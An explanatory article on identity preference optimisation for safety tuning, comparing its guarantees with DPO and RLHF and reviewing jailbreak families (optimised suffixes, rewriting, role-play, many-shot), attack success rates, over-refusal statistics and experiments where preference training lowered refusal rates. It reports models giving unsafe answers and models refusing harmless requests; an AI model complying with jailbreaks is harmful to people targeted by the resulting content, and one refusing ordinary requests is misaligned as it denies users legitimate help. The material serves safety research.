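# Identity preference optimisation for safety tuning: its guarantees and its record against jailbreaks compared with RLHF

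## Safety tuning, jailbreaks and learning from preferences

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on pairs of responses to the same request, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. Safety researchers use it to teach models to refuse harmful requests, then attack the trained models to see how often they still refuse.

A new language model learns to predict the next piece of text on web pages. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this goal differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Developers therefore add safety tuning, which is further training meant to make the model refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. Much of this training uses comparisons between answers, because people can often tell which of two answers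 is better more easily than they can write a good one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) described this advantage in *Direct Preference Optimization* as the basis of the approach.

### One safety pair, from demonstration to score

A safety pair consists of a request and two responses, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. For example, a user might ask for an email that would trick an office worker into giving away a password. In the preferred response, the model declines and offers to explain how staff can spot such emails. The rejected response is the email itself.

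Researchers rarely write these pairs by hand. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, gathered 2,949 dangerous requests from nine public datasets and combined them with known attack styles to produce more. They then ran the training requests through the models they meant to train. When a model gave a harmful answer, they used it as the rejected response and a safe answer from one of two unrelated models as the preferred one.

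Developers use the pair at the second stage of training. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy demonstrations. For the password request, it would see only the refusal and learn to make it more likely. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the family of models that Ouyang and colleagues describe. The rejected response adds an example of what to avoid, which the model doesn't get from copying demonstrations. Developers usually freeze a copy of the fine-tuned model as the reference model, and the later stages penalise the new model for departing from it.

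To collect preference data, Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, even where a request might be harmful, and asked labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. Preference training teaches a model whatever the labels favour, so the model learns to refuse only if the preference pairs favour refusing.

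The Bradley–Terry model turns these comparisons into scores. It gives every response y to a prompt x a number r(x, y), the reward, and assumes that the chance of a person preferring y_w (the "winner") to y_l (the "loser") depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Chess ratings work the same way, and Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, interpret the reward as an Elo score. Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response whose reward is 2 points higher wins 88% of comparisons, and one whose reward is 4 points higher wins 98%. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities. The model rules out cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A,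 although Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that human preferences do contain them.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate network, the reward model, to the comparisons. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. Its training loss is −log σ of the reward difference, averaged over the pairs. The reward model can score responses that no labeller saw, but it is not guaranteed to score them well.

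### Training on the scores, or directly on the pairs

RLHF then trains the language model, written π, to earn a high reward without straying far from the reference model π_ref. The objective to maximise is

average of r(x, y) over responses y that π writes − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

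KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over responses y that π writes.

Here π(y | x) is the probability of the whole response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word-pieces a model writes one at a time. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as the new model favours responses that the reference model would seldom give. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model among the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The weight τ sets the price of moving. (Many papers write β.)

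A simplified version of the password request shows the trade-off between reward and KL divergence from the reference model. There are only two possible responses, and the reference model refuses 40% of the time and writes the email 60% of the time. The reward model scores the refusal 2 points higher than the email. With τ = 1, the objective is highest when the model refuses 83% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.39. Halving τ raises the best refusal rate to 97% and the divergence to 0.78.

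Real models have too many possible responses to solve the problem this way, and because text comes in discrete tokens, developers cannot differentiate the reward with respect to the model's output. The standard tool is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The model writes responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a penalty at each token for drifting from the reference model is subtracted from the score. Another network estimates the expected score. PPO makes responses that beat the estimate more likely and the others less likely, and it limits how much the model can gain from moving far in any one update. Given the password request, the model might write a refusal, the email, or a half-refusal that appears in no safety pair, and it learns from the score of whatever it wrote.

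This takes several large models in memory at once and a lot of sampling. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, removes both the reward model and the sampling, and the derivation is short. The model that maximises the RLHF objective has a known form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/τ ) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless, but the equation can be turned round to give the reward:

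r(x, y) = τ · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + τ · log Z(x).

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is τ times a quantity that compares the new model with the old one on a single pair:

h = log( π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x) ) − log( π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ).

This is the log-ratio gap. It measures how much training has raised the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. In the toy example h is 2 when τ = 1 and 4 when τ = 0.5, which is the reward lead divided by τ in each case. Putting τh where the reward difference stood in the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

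L_DPO = −average of log σ(τh) over the preference pairs.

An untrained copy of the reference model has h = 0 on every pair and a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by pushing h up, and it pushes hardest on pairs the model still orders wrongly.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that DPO and RLHF lead to the same model under certain conditions. As restated by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, these include that Bradley–Terry fits the preferences perfectly and that the reward function is optimal. In practice, the two methods also learn from different text. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, class DPO and IPO as offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of responses, and RLHF with PPO as an online method, which learns from responses the model generates during training. Offline training is cheap,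 and Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues put the cost of a DPO run on 2,000 safety pairs at about $3 for a model with 8 billion parameters.

### Attacks, and how tests score them

Asking outright for the password email is a direct harmful request. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a safety-trained model answer such a request when it would otherwise refuse. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes safety evaluations, which use ordinary or barely disguised prompts, from jailbreak evaluations, which use prompts built to defeat the safeguards. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind that methodology, tested 39 models, and all of them did worse under jailbreaks than on the ordinary safety prompts.

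Four families of attack come up again and again in the literature.

- Optimised suffixes are strings of text that a search program adds to the end of a request, adjusting them until the model becomes likely to comply. The best-known version, GCG, uses the model's gradients and so needs access to its weights. A suffix found on one model may still work on another: *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) cites an earlier test in which suffixes from the open model Vicuna succeeded on ChatGPT-4 65.1% of the time.
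- In rewriting attacks, a second language model rephrases the request, reads the target's reply and tries again. PAIR is the usual example, and it needs no access to the weights.
- Role-play attacks assign the model a persona that supposedly has no safety rules.
- Many-shot attacks fill a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying. As *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) notes, they succeed more often as the number of examples grows.

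The usual measure of jailbreak resistance is the attack success rate (ASR). *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the share of test prompts that elicit the harmful behaviour. A classifier judges the responses, so any errors it makes affect the ASR. Each ASR is measured for a particular attack, and HarmBench includes 18 attack methods, one of which is the direct request. Across 33 models and defences, every attack had a low ASR on at least one model, and every model did badly against at least one attack. A low ASR on direct requests, or on one kind of suffix, therefore doesn't show that a model resists other attacks.

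It also does not cover over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A typical example, from *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), is refusing to explain how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a running program. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces the problem to the training data. A model trained on harmful requests paired with refusals can learn to treat harmless wording in those requests as a cue to refuse.

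A model that refuses every message has an ASR of zero against every attack, but its over-refusal rate is 100% and nobody would use it. If a model never refuses, its over-refusal rate is zero, but it will write the password email on request. Some real models come close to this second case. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found that DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of harmless prompts on one benchmark but gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of the toxic ones. Airavata-7B did badly on both measures, refusing 40.70% of the harmless prompts and giving unsafe answers to 11.70% of the toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B kept both rates below 1%.

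Across the 21 models in that audit, the two rates had almost no correlation (−0.03). *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) describes a trade-off in which safety training often makes answers safer but increases refusals of harmless prompts. Both findings can hold, because training a given model to refuse more may well raise its refusals across the board, while differences between models from different developers mostly reflect how well each one learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The trade-off within one model matters more when comparing training methods, because a method can achieve a lower ASR simply by refusing more.

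Commercial systems combine refusal training with other defences, including input and output filters and monitors that read a model's reasoning, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. FAR.AI found reusable jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at under $300 each, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. These costs reflect all the defences together, so they cannot be used to determine which preference loss works best.

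### IPO as a baseline

A baseline is a method that researchers run on the same model, data and attacks as a new one, to show how much the new one adds. It should be familiar and need little compute, and DPO and IPO meet both requirements. It also needs decent settings, which are harder for outsiders to check. The researchers who tune the baseline are usually the ones proposing the new method, and almost any method looks good next to a badly tuned baseline.

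Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced IPO, which keeps DPO's preference pairs and reference model but replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. Both losses depend on h, the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one under the trained model, minus the same log-odds under the reference model. DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows, whereas IPO's is lowest at a fixed value of h set by the regularisation strength τ.

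*InstructionCP* (2024) uses the name "Identity Policy Optimization" for identity preference optimisation (IPO). Interior-point policy optimisation and implicit preference optimisation are different methods that share the abbreviation, so a results table with a row marked "IPO" is worth checking against the paper's citations.

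## The case for IPO: a bounded objective without a reward model

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues object to two assumptions in RLHF: that scores can replace comparisons between pairs, and that a reward model can accurately score text unlike its training data. DPO avoids only the second, so they designed IPO to avoid both.

### One objective for three methods

The argument starts from a formula that covers RLHF, DPO and IPO. Write p(y ≻ y′) for the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y′. (The prompt stays fixed, so the formulas below leave it out.) Write μ for the fixed model that produced the responses in the preference data. The language model π should then maximise

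average of Ψ( p(y ≻ y′) ) over y from π and y′ from μ − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Ψ (the Greek letter psi) is any function of a probability that never falls as the probability rises. It sets how much each increase in the chance of winning a comparison is worth. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) uses a lower-case ψ differently, for a loss on the log-ratio gap.

Suppose first that Ψ is the logit (log-odds) function, Ψ(q) = log( q/(1 − q) ). Under Bradley–Terry, p(y ≻ y′) equals σ( r(y) − r(y′) ). The logit undoes σ, which leaves r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ gives r(y) minus a constant, which doesn't affect which model is best. This gives the RLHF objective, and DPO has the same optimum. The team also proved that RLHF and DPO agree when preferences don't follow Bradley–Terry, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite.

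For IPO, Ψ is the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, which gives the method its name. The average is now an ordinary win rate,

g(y) = average of p(y ≻ y′) over y′ from μ,

and the model should win as many comparisons against μ as it can, less the KL penalty. No reward appears anywhere. A win rate also exists when people's preferences run in a circle, which Bradley–Terry cannot represent.

### What goes wrong with log-odds

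The logit stretches differences between probabilities near 0 and 1. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to its log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.33%. RLHF and DPO therefore give equal weight to the two improvements, while IPO's identity function gives the first 30 times as much weight as the second.

The logit of a probability of 1 is infinite, so if everyone prefers y to y′, Bradley–Terry can only match the data with an infinite difference in reward. The optimal model then gives y′ a probability of zero whatever the value of τ, so the KL penalty has no effect.

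Small datasets often show unanimous preferences, even though people are rarely unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a response that 80% of people prefer. With three labels, there is a 51% chance that all three favour it, making the observed preference 100%. With one label, the observed preference is always 100% for one response or the other, and one time in five it is for the wrong one. DPO's optimum would then give the better response zero probability.

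Preference pairs normally have one label each. Hu and colleagues point out that some public preference datasets have this form, and they show that DPO's optimum on such data doesn't depend on the reference model. Safety pairs usually have one label too, with no record of how many people would agree with it. In practice, DPO-trained models stay closer to the reference model than this result suggests, which Hu and colleagues attribute to implicit limits on training.

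*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives the same reason for using an IPO loss in safety alignment: DPO's implicit reward is unbounded and can outweigh the KL term, whereas a preference probability cannot exceed 1.

### From win rates to a squared loss

A developer could maximise the IPO objective with reinforcement learning, using g(y) as the reward, but would first have to estimate g. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found a way to reach the same optimum directly from labelled pairs.

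The first task is to find the optimal model. Divide the objective by τ and collect everything into one average over responses y from π:

average of [ g(y)/τ − log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ].

Now define a candidate model

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( g(y)/τ ) / Z,

which is the RLHF optimum with the win rate g in place of the reward. Substituting π* into the average turns it into log Z − KL(π ‖ π*). Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π*.

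Z cancels here just as it did for DPO. Write h(y, y′) for the log-ratio gap between any two responses, labelled or not. For the optimal model,

h*(y, y′) = ( g(y) − g(y′) ) / τ.

The best gap between two responses is the difference in their win rates, divided by τ. Training can therefore treat the problem as regression, with this value as the target:

L(π) = average of [ h(y, y′) − ( g(y) − g(y′) )/τ ]² over independent draws y and y′ from μ.

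The loss is zero at π*. To show that it has no other minimum, the team assumed that μ and π_ref can produce exactly the same set of responses (their support) and considered only models with that support. L is then a quadratic function of the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. Starting from a minimum, the only way to change the logits without changing L is to add the same number to all of them, which leaves every probability unchanged.

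The dataset contains labels but not g, so IPO replaces the target with I(y, y′)/τ, where I(y, y′) is 1 if the labeller preferred y and 0 if the labeller preferred y′. This works because the errors cancel across pairs, even though the average label for a given pair, p(y ≻ y′), generally differs from g(y) − g(y′).

To see why, write u(y) = log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ), so that h(y, y′) = u(y) − u(y′). If we expand the two squared losses, the only difference that could matter is in the term where h multiplies the target. With either target, that term averages to the mean of u(y) · (2g(y) − 1), divided by τ. This calculation requires y and y′ to be independent draws from μ, and it uses the fact that g averages ½ because μ wins half of its comparisons against itself.

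Each labelled pair then counts twice, once as (y_w, y_l) with label 1 and once as (y_l, y_w) with label 0. Swapping the responses only changes the sign of h, so the two terms combine:

½ [ (h − 1/τ)² + h² ] = ( h − 1/(2τ) )² + 1/(4τ²).

The last term is a constant. Dropping it leaves the IPO loss:

L_IPO = average of ( h − 1/(2τ) )² over the preference pairs.

The target gap of 1/(2τ) is thus the midpoint between the two targets, 1/τ and 0. The published version of the paper multiplies the loss by τ, which rescales the gradients but does not move the minimum. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) also proves that the IPO loss and the regularised win-rate objective have the same optimum among models with the right support.

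### The bound and its conditions

A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so the win rates of two responses differ by at most 1. The formula for h* therefore guarantees that, at the optimum, the log-odds between any two responses differ from the reference model's by at most 1/τ.

This limit is twice the target gap because the loss sets a target for each labelled pair, and the effects add up along a chain of comparisons. If people always agree on a ranking of n responses, and μ produces each equally often, the win rates of the best and worst responses differ by (n − 1)/n. The gap between the best and worst is then 1/(2τ) with two responses and 2/(3τ) with three, and it approaches 1/τ as n grows.

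The objective itself limits the KL divergence from the reference model. The optimal model must score at least as high on the objective as the reference model, whose penalty is zero. Its gain in win rate must therefore be at least as large as its penalty, τ · KL. That gain can't exceed 1, so the divergence is at most 1/τ.

At τ = 0.1 both limits are 10. That still allows a lot of change, since a shift of 10 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 22,000. But the developer sets the limit, and it holds however one-sided the labels are. This does not establish whether a bounded shift is enough to secure a refusal.

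The guarantee depends on the assumption about support. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show this with a reference model that gives three responses equally often and a dataset that compares only two of them. The loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two, but it is equally low whether the trained model gives the third response 1% of the time or 99%. Without the assumption, the loss controls only the relative probabilities of responses in the data and does not limit KL divergence. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, argue that real datasets almost never contain enough comparisons to determine the whole model, so the KL control fails for IPO as it does for DPO. This objection is hard to answer for a language model because the number of possible responses is so large.

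The choice of μ also affects the optimum. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses the formula for the optimum to study the roles of μ and the reference model separately. Suppose people always prefer A to B and B to C. If μ produces the three equally often, the win rates of A and B differ by 0.33. If μ produces C 90% of the time and the other two 5% each, both A and B win nearly always, and their win rates differ by only 0.05. At τ = 0.1, the optimal gap between A and B falls from 3.3 to 0.5, even though preferences haven't changed. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, proposed an online version that replaces μ with the model being trained.

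Finally, the guarantee applies to the exact optimum, which developers rarely reach in training. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, proved that limits on training such as early stopping or weight decay can stop DPO from matching RLHF. They expect a similar problem for IPO, whose derivation also assumes that training can reach any model.

### IPO and DPO on the same pair

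The difference between the losses is easiest to see on one pair that many people have labelled. Let q be the share who prefer y to y′. The average IPO loss is

q · ( h − 1/(2τ) )² + (1 − q) · ( h + 1/(2τ) )²,

which is lowest at h = (2q − 1)/(2τ). The DPO loss, with β for its regularisation weight, is lowest where σ(βh) = q, or h = logit(q)/β. Setting both τ and β to 0.1 gives these values:

| Share preferring y (q) | Best gap under IPO | Best gap under DPO |
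|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 4.1 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 13.9 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 22.0 |
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 46.0 |
| 1 | 5 | infinite |

Suppose the reference model gives the two responses equally often. With q = 0.9, the IPO-trained model gives the dispreferred one 1.8% of the time, and the DPO-trained model gives it about once in 3.5 billion attempts. Equal values of τ and β don't regularise the two methods equally strongly, so the columns are not a fair comparison of tuned methods. A larger β would shrink every finite number in the DPO column, but the last entry would stay infinite.

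The table also shows that a noisy label causes only a limited error in IPO. If 80% of people prefer y and the only label favours it, q is 1 in the data, so IPO's best gap rises from 3 to 5 and DPO's rises from 13.9 to infinity. If the only label goes against y, IPO's best gap is −5 and DPO's is minus infinity.

During training, the slope of each loss determines which way h moves. The IPO loss has slope 2( h − 1/(2τ) ), which is negative below the target gap and positive above it. If training on other pairs pushes h past its target on this one, the IPO loss pulls it back. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) gives the slope of the DPO loss as −βσ(−βh), which approaches zero as h grows but stays negative. At β = 0.1 it is −0.05 when h = 0, −0.038 when h = 5 and −0.0007 when h = 50. DPO therefore never pulls h back, but its push becomes so weak that a short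 training run will end with h far from infinity. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can curb the overfitting.

IPO's squared loss also has drawbacks. At τ = 0.1, its slope is −10 when h = 0, and the slope's magnitude grows with distance from the target. Hu and colleagues warn that unbounded slopes can destabilise training. The factor of τ in the published version helps at the start by making the slope −1 for any τ.

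Another criticism of IPO, made in *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), is that it sets the same target for every pair, which exaggerates slight preferences and holds back strong ones. This is accurate, but one label per pair does not record how strong the preference is. DPO cannot distinguish strong preferences from slight ones on such data either, because its optimum is infinite for every pair.

Hu and colleagues also object that both losses move the model even where it needs no correction. At the start of training h is zero on every pair, and moving it away from zero can almost always lower either loss. Suppose 90% of people prefer y, and the reference model already gives y 90% of the time. IPO with τ = 0.1 adds 4 to the log-odds, which raises the model's rate to 99.8%. Hu and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that a loss of this kind can't improve the model on prompts where it is poor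 without also moving it on prompts where it was already ideal. Their ideal is a model whose answers reflect the spread of people's preferences. IPO's objective is to win comparisons, and by that standard 99.8% is an improvement. The loss of variety is a real drawback for requests with several good answers. It matters less for a harmful request, where nobody wants the model to comply in proportion to the minority who would like it to.

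### The bandit experiments

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested these predictions on bandit problems, in which a model chooses from a fixed list of options rather than generating text. They solved the simplest case by hand. It has two options, one of which always wins, and a reference model that picks each option half of the time. DPO's optimal policy picks the winner 100% of the time for every τ. IPO's picks it with probability σ(1/(2τ)), which is 51% at τ = 10, 62% at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1.

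They then trained models on three comparisons among three options, in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. They trained for 18,000 steps with each of 10 random seeds. DPO always ended up choosing A, however strong the regularisation. IPO stayed close to the reference model when τ was large. With a uniform reference model, solving the IPO loss for these data gives A, B and C probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23% at τ = 1, and 96%, 3% and 0.1% at τ = 0.1.

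In a larger test, people were indifferent between all 1,000 options, so the right answer was to choose uniformly. The test used 1,000 random comparisons, so each option appeared in about two. By chance, some options only won and many only lost. At low τ, both methods fit this noise, and DPO pushed some of the losers to a probability of about e^−57. As τ rose, IPO returned to a nearly uniform choice, but the constraint still had no effect on DPO. In a version with 100 options and between 100 and 1,000 comparisons, both methods approached the uniform answer as the data grew, but IPO needed far fewer comparisons.

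These two tests favour IPO by design. The reference model was also uniform, so the right answer was to leave the model unchanged, and any method that keeps a model near its starting point will do well. The tests show that τ controls IPO when the data are limited, but not that IPO learns more from informative comparisons.

Two other experiments are harder to interpret. One was meant to show that DPO eliminates an option that never wins, but the dataset printed in the paper contains no comparison involving that option. Neither loss would directly change the option's log-odds on that dataset, so those data can't have produced the plotted result. The other experiment has four options and some circular preferences. The team reports that at τ = 0.1 IPO favours the fourth option, which beats each of the others 75% of the time, whereas DPO favours the first, which beats the second 99% of the time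 but loses to each of the other two 75% of the time. But when pairs are sampled evenly, the DPO loss ranks options by their total wins. That also puts the fourth option first, so the loss alone doesn't explain the reported difference.

Hu and colleagues ran a similar three-option test, but used the true preference probabilities instead of single outcomes. IPO and DPO both collapsed onto one option when regularisation was very weak and returned to the reference model when it was strong. DPO's failure therefore depends on data that look unanimous, and τ regularises both methods when the data record how divided people are.

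None of these experiments involved a language model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues left such tests to future work, and Hu and colleagues note that the IPO paper contains no test on real preference data. The case for IPO at this point was a derivation supported by small simulations.

### The regularisation in a reward model

In theory, RLHF should fail as badly as DPO, because both use the logit as Ψ and unanimous labels imply infinite rewards in both. Yet RLHF seems to hold up better in practice. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this is because developers regularise the reward model, so it never fits the data that closely and gives the preferred response a higher score but not an infinite one. With finite scores, the KL penalty can still keep the language model near the reference model.

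DPO loses this protection when it removes the reward model. Calandriello and colleagues, a team that includes most of IPO's inventors, later made the same argument, that the learned reward was an important source of regularisation and that without it DPO can drift towards always giving the same response. IPO restores the limit by building it into the objective, so its advantage is clearest over DPO, which has neither a bounded objective nor a reward model. Compared with RLHF, IPO saves computation and avoids the Bradley–Terry assumption, but this argument gives no reason to expect a better-regularised model.

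## What the guarantee leaves open for refusals

IPO's guarantee limits how far training can move a model from its reference model. On most requests, this protects the model from overfitting to a few labels. But on a harmful request, the reference model may comply most of the time, so a safety trainer wants a large change. The guarantee limits the effect of good labels as well as bad ones, so it also limits how far training can move the model toward refusal.

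### A limit on how far harm can fall

Suppose every possible response to a harmful request is either a refusal or a compliant answer, and everyone prefers any refusal to any compliant answer but has no preference between two responses of the same kind. If a share m of μ's responses comply, a refusal wins m + (1 − m)/2 of its comparisons and a compliant answer wins m/2. The difference is ½ for every m, so at IPO's optimum the log-odds of refusing rise by 1/(2τ), the target gap. The odds of compliance therefore fall by only a factor of e^(1/(2τ)).

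The effect depends on how often the reference model complied to begin with. Suppose it complies with a direct harmful request 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1), a jailbreak raises its compliance to 99.9%, and the whole gap carries over to the disguised request.

| Target gap | τ | Compliance after training, direct request | Compliance after training, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 55% | 99% |
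| 5 | 0.1 | 5.7% | 87% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.04% | 4.3% |
| 15 | 0.033 | 0.0003% | 0.03% |

These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not measurements. The jailbreak column may well be too optimistic, because IPO's derivation does not guarantee that the gap carries over to a disguised request.

If an attacker can ask repeatedly and the attempts are independent, a 5.7% chance of the harmful answer on each attempt gives the attacker an even chance of getting it within 12 tries. At 0.04%, that takes about 1,700 tries. A test that samples one response per request would therefore make the model with the 5.7% rate look safer than it is.

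### Pairs that stay in the wrong order

A trainer might expect that once the loss on a safety pair reaches zero, the model at least gives the refusal a higher probability than the harmful response. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, proved that this can fail for IPO. If

log( π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) < −1/(2τ),

then a model with zero loss on the pair still gives the rejected response the higher probability. The reason is that zero loss means h = 1/(2τ), so training adds exactly 1/(2τ) to the reference model's log-odds. If those log-odds were lower than −1/(2τ), the sum is still negative. At τ = 0.1, this happens whenever the reference model makes the harmful response more than 148 times as likely as the refusal. The training loss would show a perfect fit.

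Even when IPO's target margin is large enough to reverse a pair's order, the pair can stay in the wrong order for most of training. Suppose τ = 0.1 and the reference model favours the harmful response over the refusal by 4 in log-odds. The IPO loss on the pair starts at 25, and the model comes to favour the refusal only when the loss falls below 1.

DPO has no fixed cut-off, but Chen and colleagues found a similar difficulty. If the reference model favours the rejected response by c in log-odds, DPO corrects the order only once its loss on the pair falls to −log σ(βc). The loss starts at 0.69, and at β = 0.1 it must fall to 0.47 for c = 5 and to 0.007 for c = 50. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly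 ordered pairs by the time the validation loss was lowest. Most of the fall in loss came from widening the gap on pairs that were already in the right order.

Across several common preference datasets, released models trained with DPO or RLHF gave the preferred response the higher probability less than 60% of the time. On one of those datasets, AlpacaFarm, four such models did so only 40% to 42% of the time, although exact optimisation of their objectives would typically have given more than 90%. None of these experiments used IPO, so they show how hard it is to reorder pairs in practice but do not test the IPO proposition.

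A model can also rank the refusal above the harmful answer in every safety pair and still comply most of the time. Suppose it gives one standard refusal 10% of the time and divides the other 90% evenly among a thousand different harmful answers. Each harmful answer has a probability of 0.09%, so the refusal always ranks higher, yet the model complies nine times out of ten. Long answers make this more likely, because a response's probability shrinks as it gets longer. Chen and colleagues note the effect of length and do not propose ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality.

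### Probability that moves to a third response

The IPO loss controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, as Jiang and colleagues note. Both probabilities can fall, as long as the rejected response's falls faster, and the lost probability has to go to other responses.

Suppose the reference model refuses the password request 10% of the time, writes the email in the safety pair 45% of the time, and writes a different phishing email the remaining 45%. A target gap of 5 requires the refusal to become 33 times as likely as the first email. A model that refuses 97% of the time and never writes the second email meets this condition. So does a model that refuses 1% of the time and writes the second email 99% of the time. Both models have zero loss, but the second model complies more often than the reference model.

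*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for cases where the preferred responses become less likely on average while the loss falls. This is harmless if the probability shifts to other refusals, but the researchers call it catastrophic if it shifts to responses with the opposite meaning.

Their explanation starts from how a model chooses its next token. The model turns the text so far into a vector and scores each candidate token by multiplying this vector with the token's own output vector. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the text's vector along the difference between the two output vectors. Because the two words have similar meanings, the subtraction removes much of what their vectors share, and what remains can point towards "Yes".

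For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity that predicts the problem. Let s(y) be the sum of the vectors that the model computes as it reads response y. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

CHES = s(y_w) · s(y_l) − ‖s(y_w)‖².

A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly and that training on the pair is likely to lower the probability of the preferred one. The analysis covers both IPO and DPO. Both losses depend on the pair only through h, so on a single pair they push the model in the same direction, differing only in strength, until h passes IPO's target. IPO's push then reverses, but much of the drop in the preferred response's probability may already have happened.

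The team trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two models that already had some safety training, solely to increase refusals. They took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and sampled two responses to each from the model under training. A judge model marked each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. When both responses were of the same kind, a reward model chose the preferred one. After one pass of DPO over these pairs, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

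Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with IPO at τ = 0.01, a target gap of 50, and report that it could unalign the models in the same way. They also measured the average change in the log-probability of the preferred responses:

| Training | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, IPO | Llama, DPO | Llama, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs sampled from the model | −59.2 | −73.4 | −48.1 | −65.9 |
| Same pairs, plus a term rewarding the preferred response | +20.2 | +10.1 | +28.6 | +20.3 |
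| Human-labelled pairs from other models | +54.6 | +27.4 | +24.9 | +26.2 |
| The 5% of sampled pairs with the lowest CHES scores | −45.7 | −45.9 | −27.7 | −29.2 |

On the sampled pairs, the probability of the preferred responses fell at least as much under IPO as under DPO. The table shows that a squared loss with a finite target doesn't prevent this drop, but the runs varied too widely, especially for Llama, to show that IPO is worse.

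The cause was largely the data. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. In the human-labelled set, by contrast, each pair contained one refusal and one harmful answer. Training on those pairs raised the probability of the preferred responses, and DPO on them did not reduce refusals. Pairs of this kind are therefore much less prone to this failure than one would expect from the headline figures.

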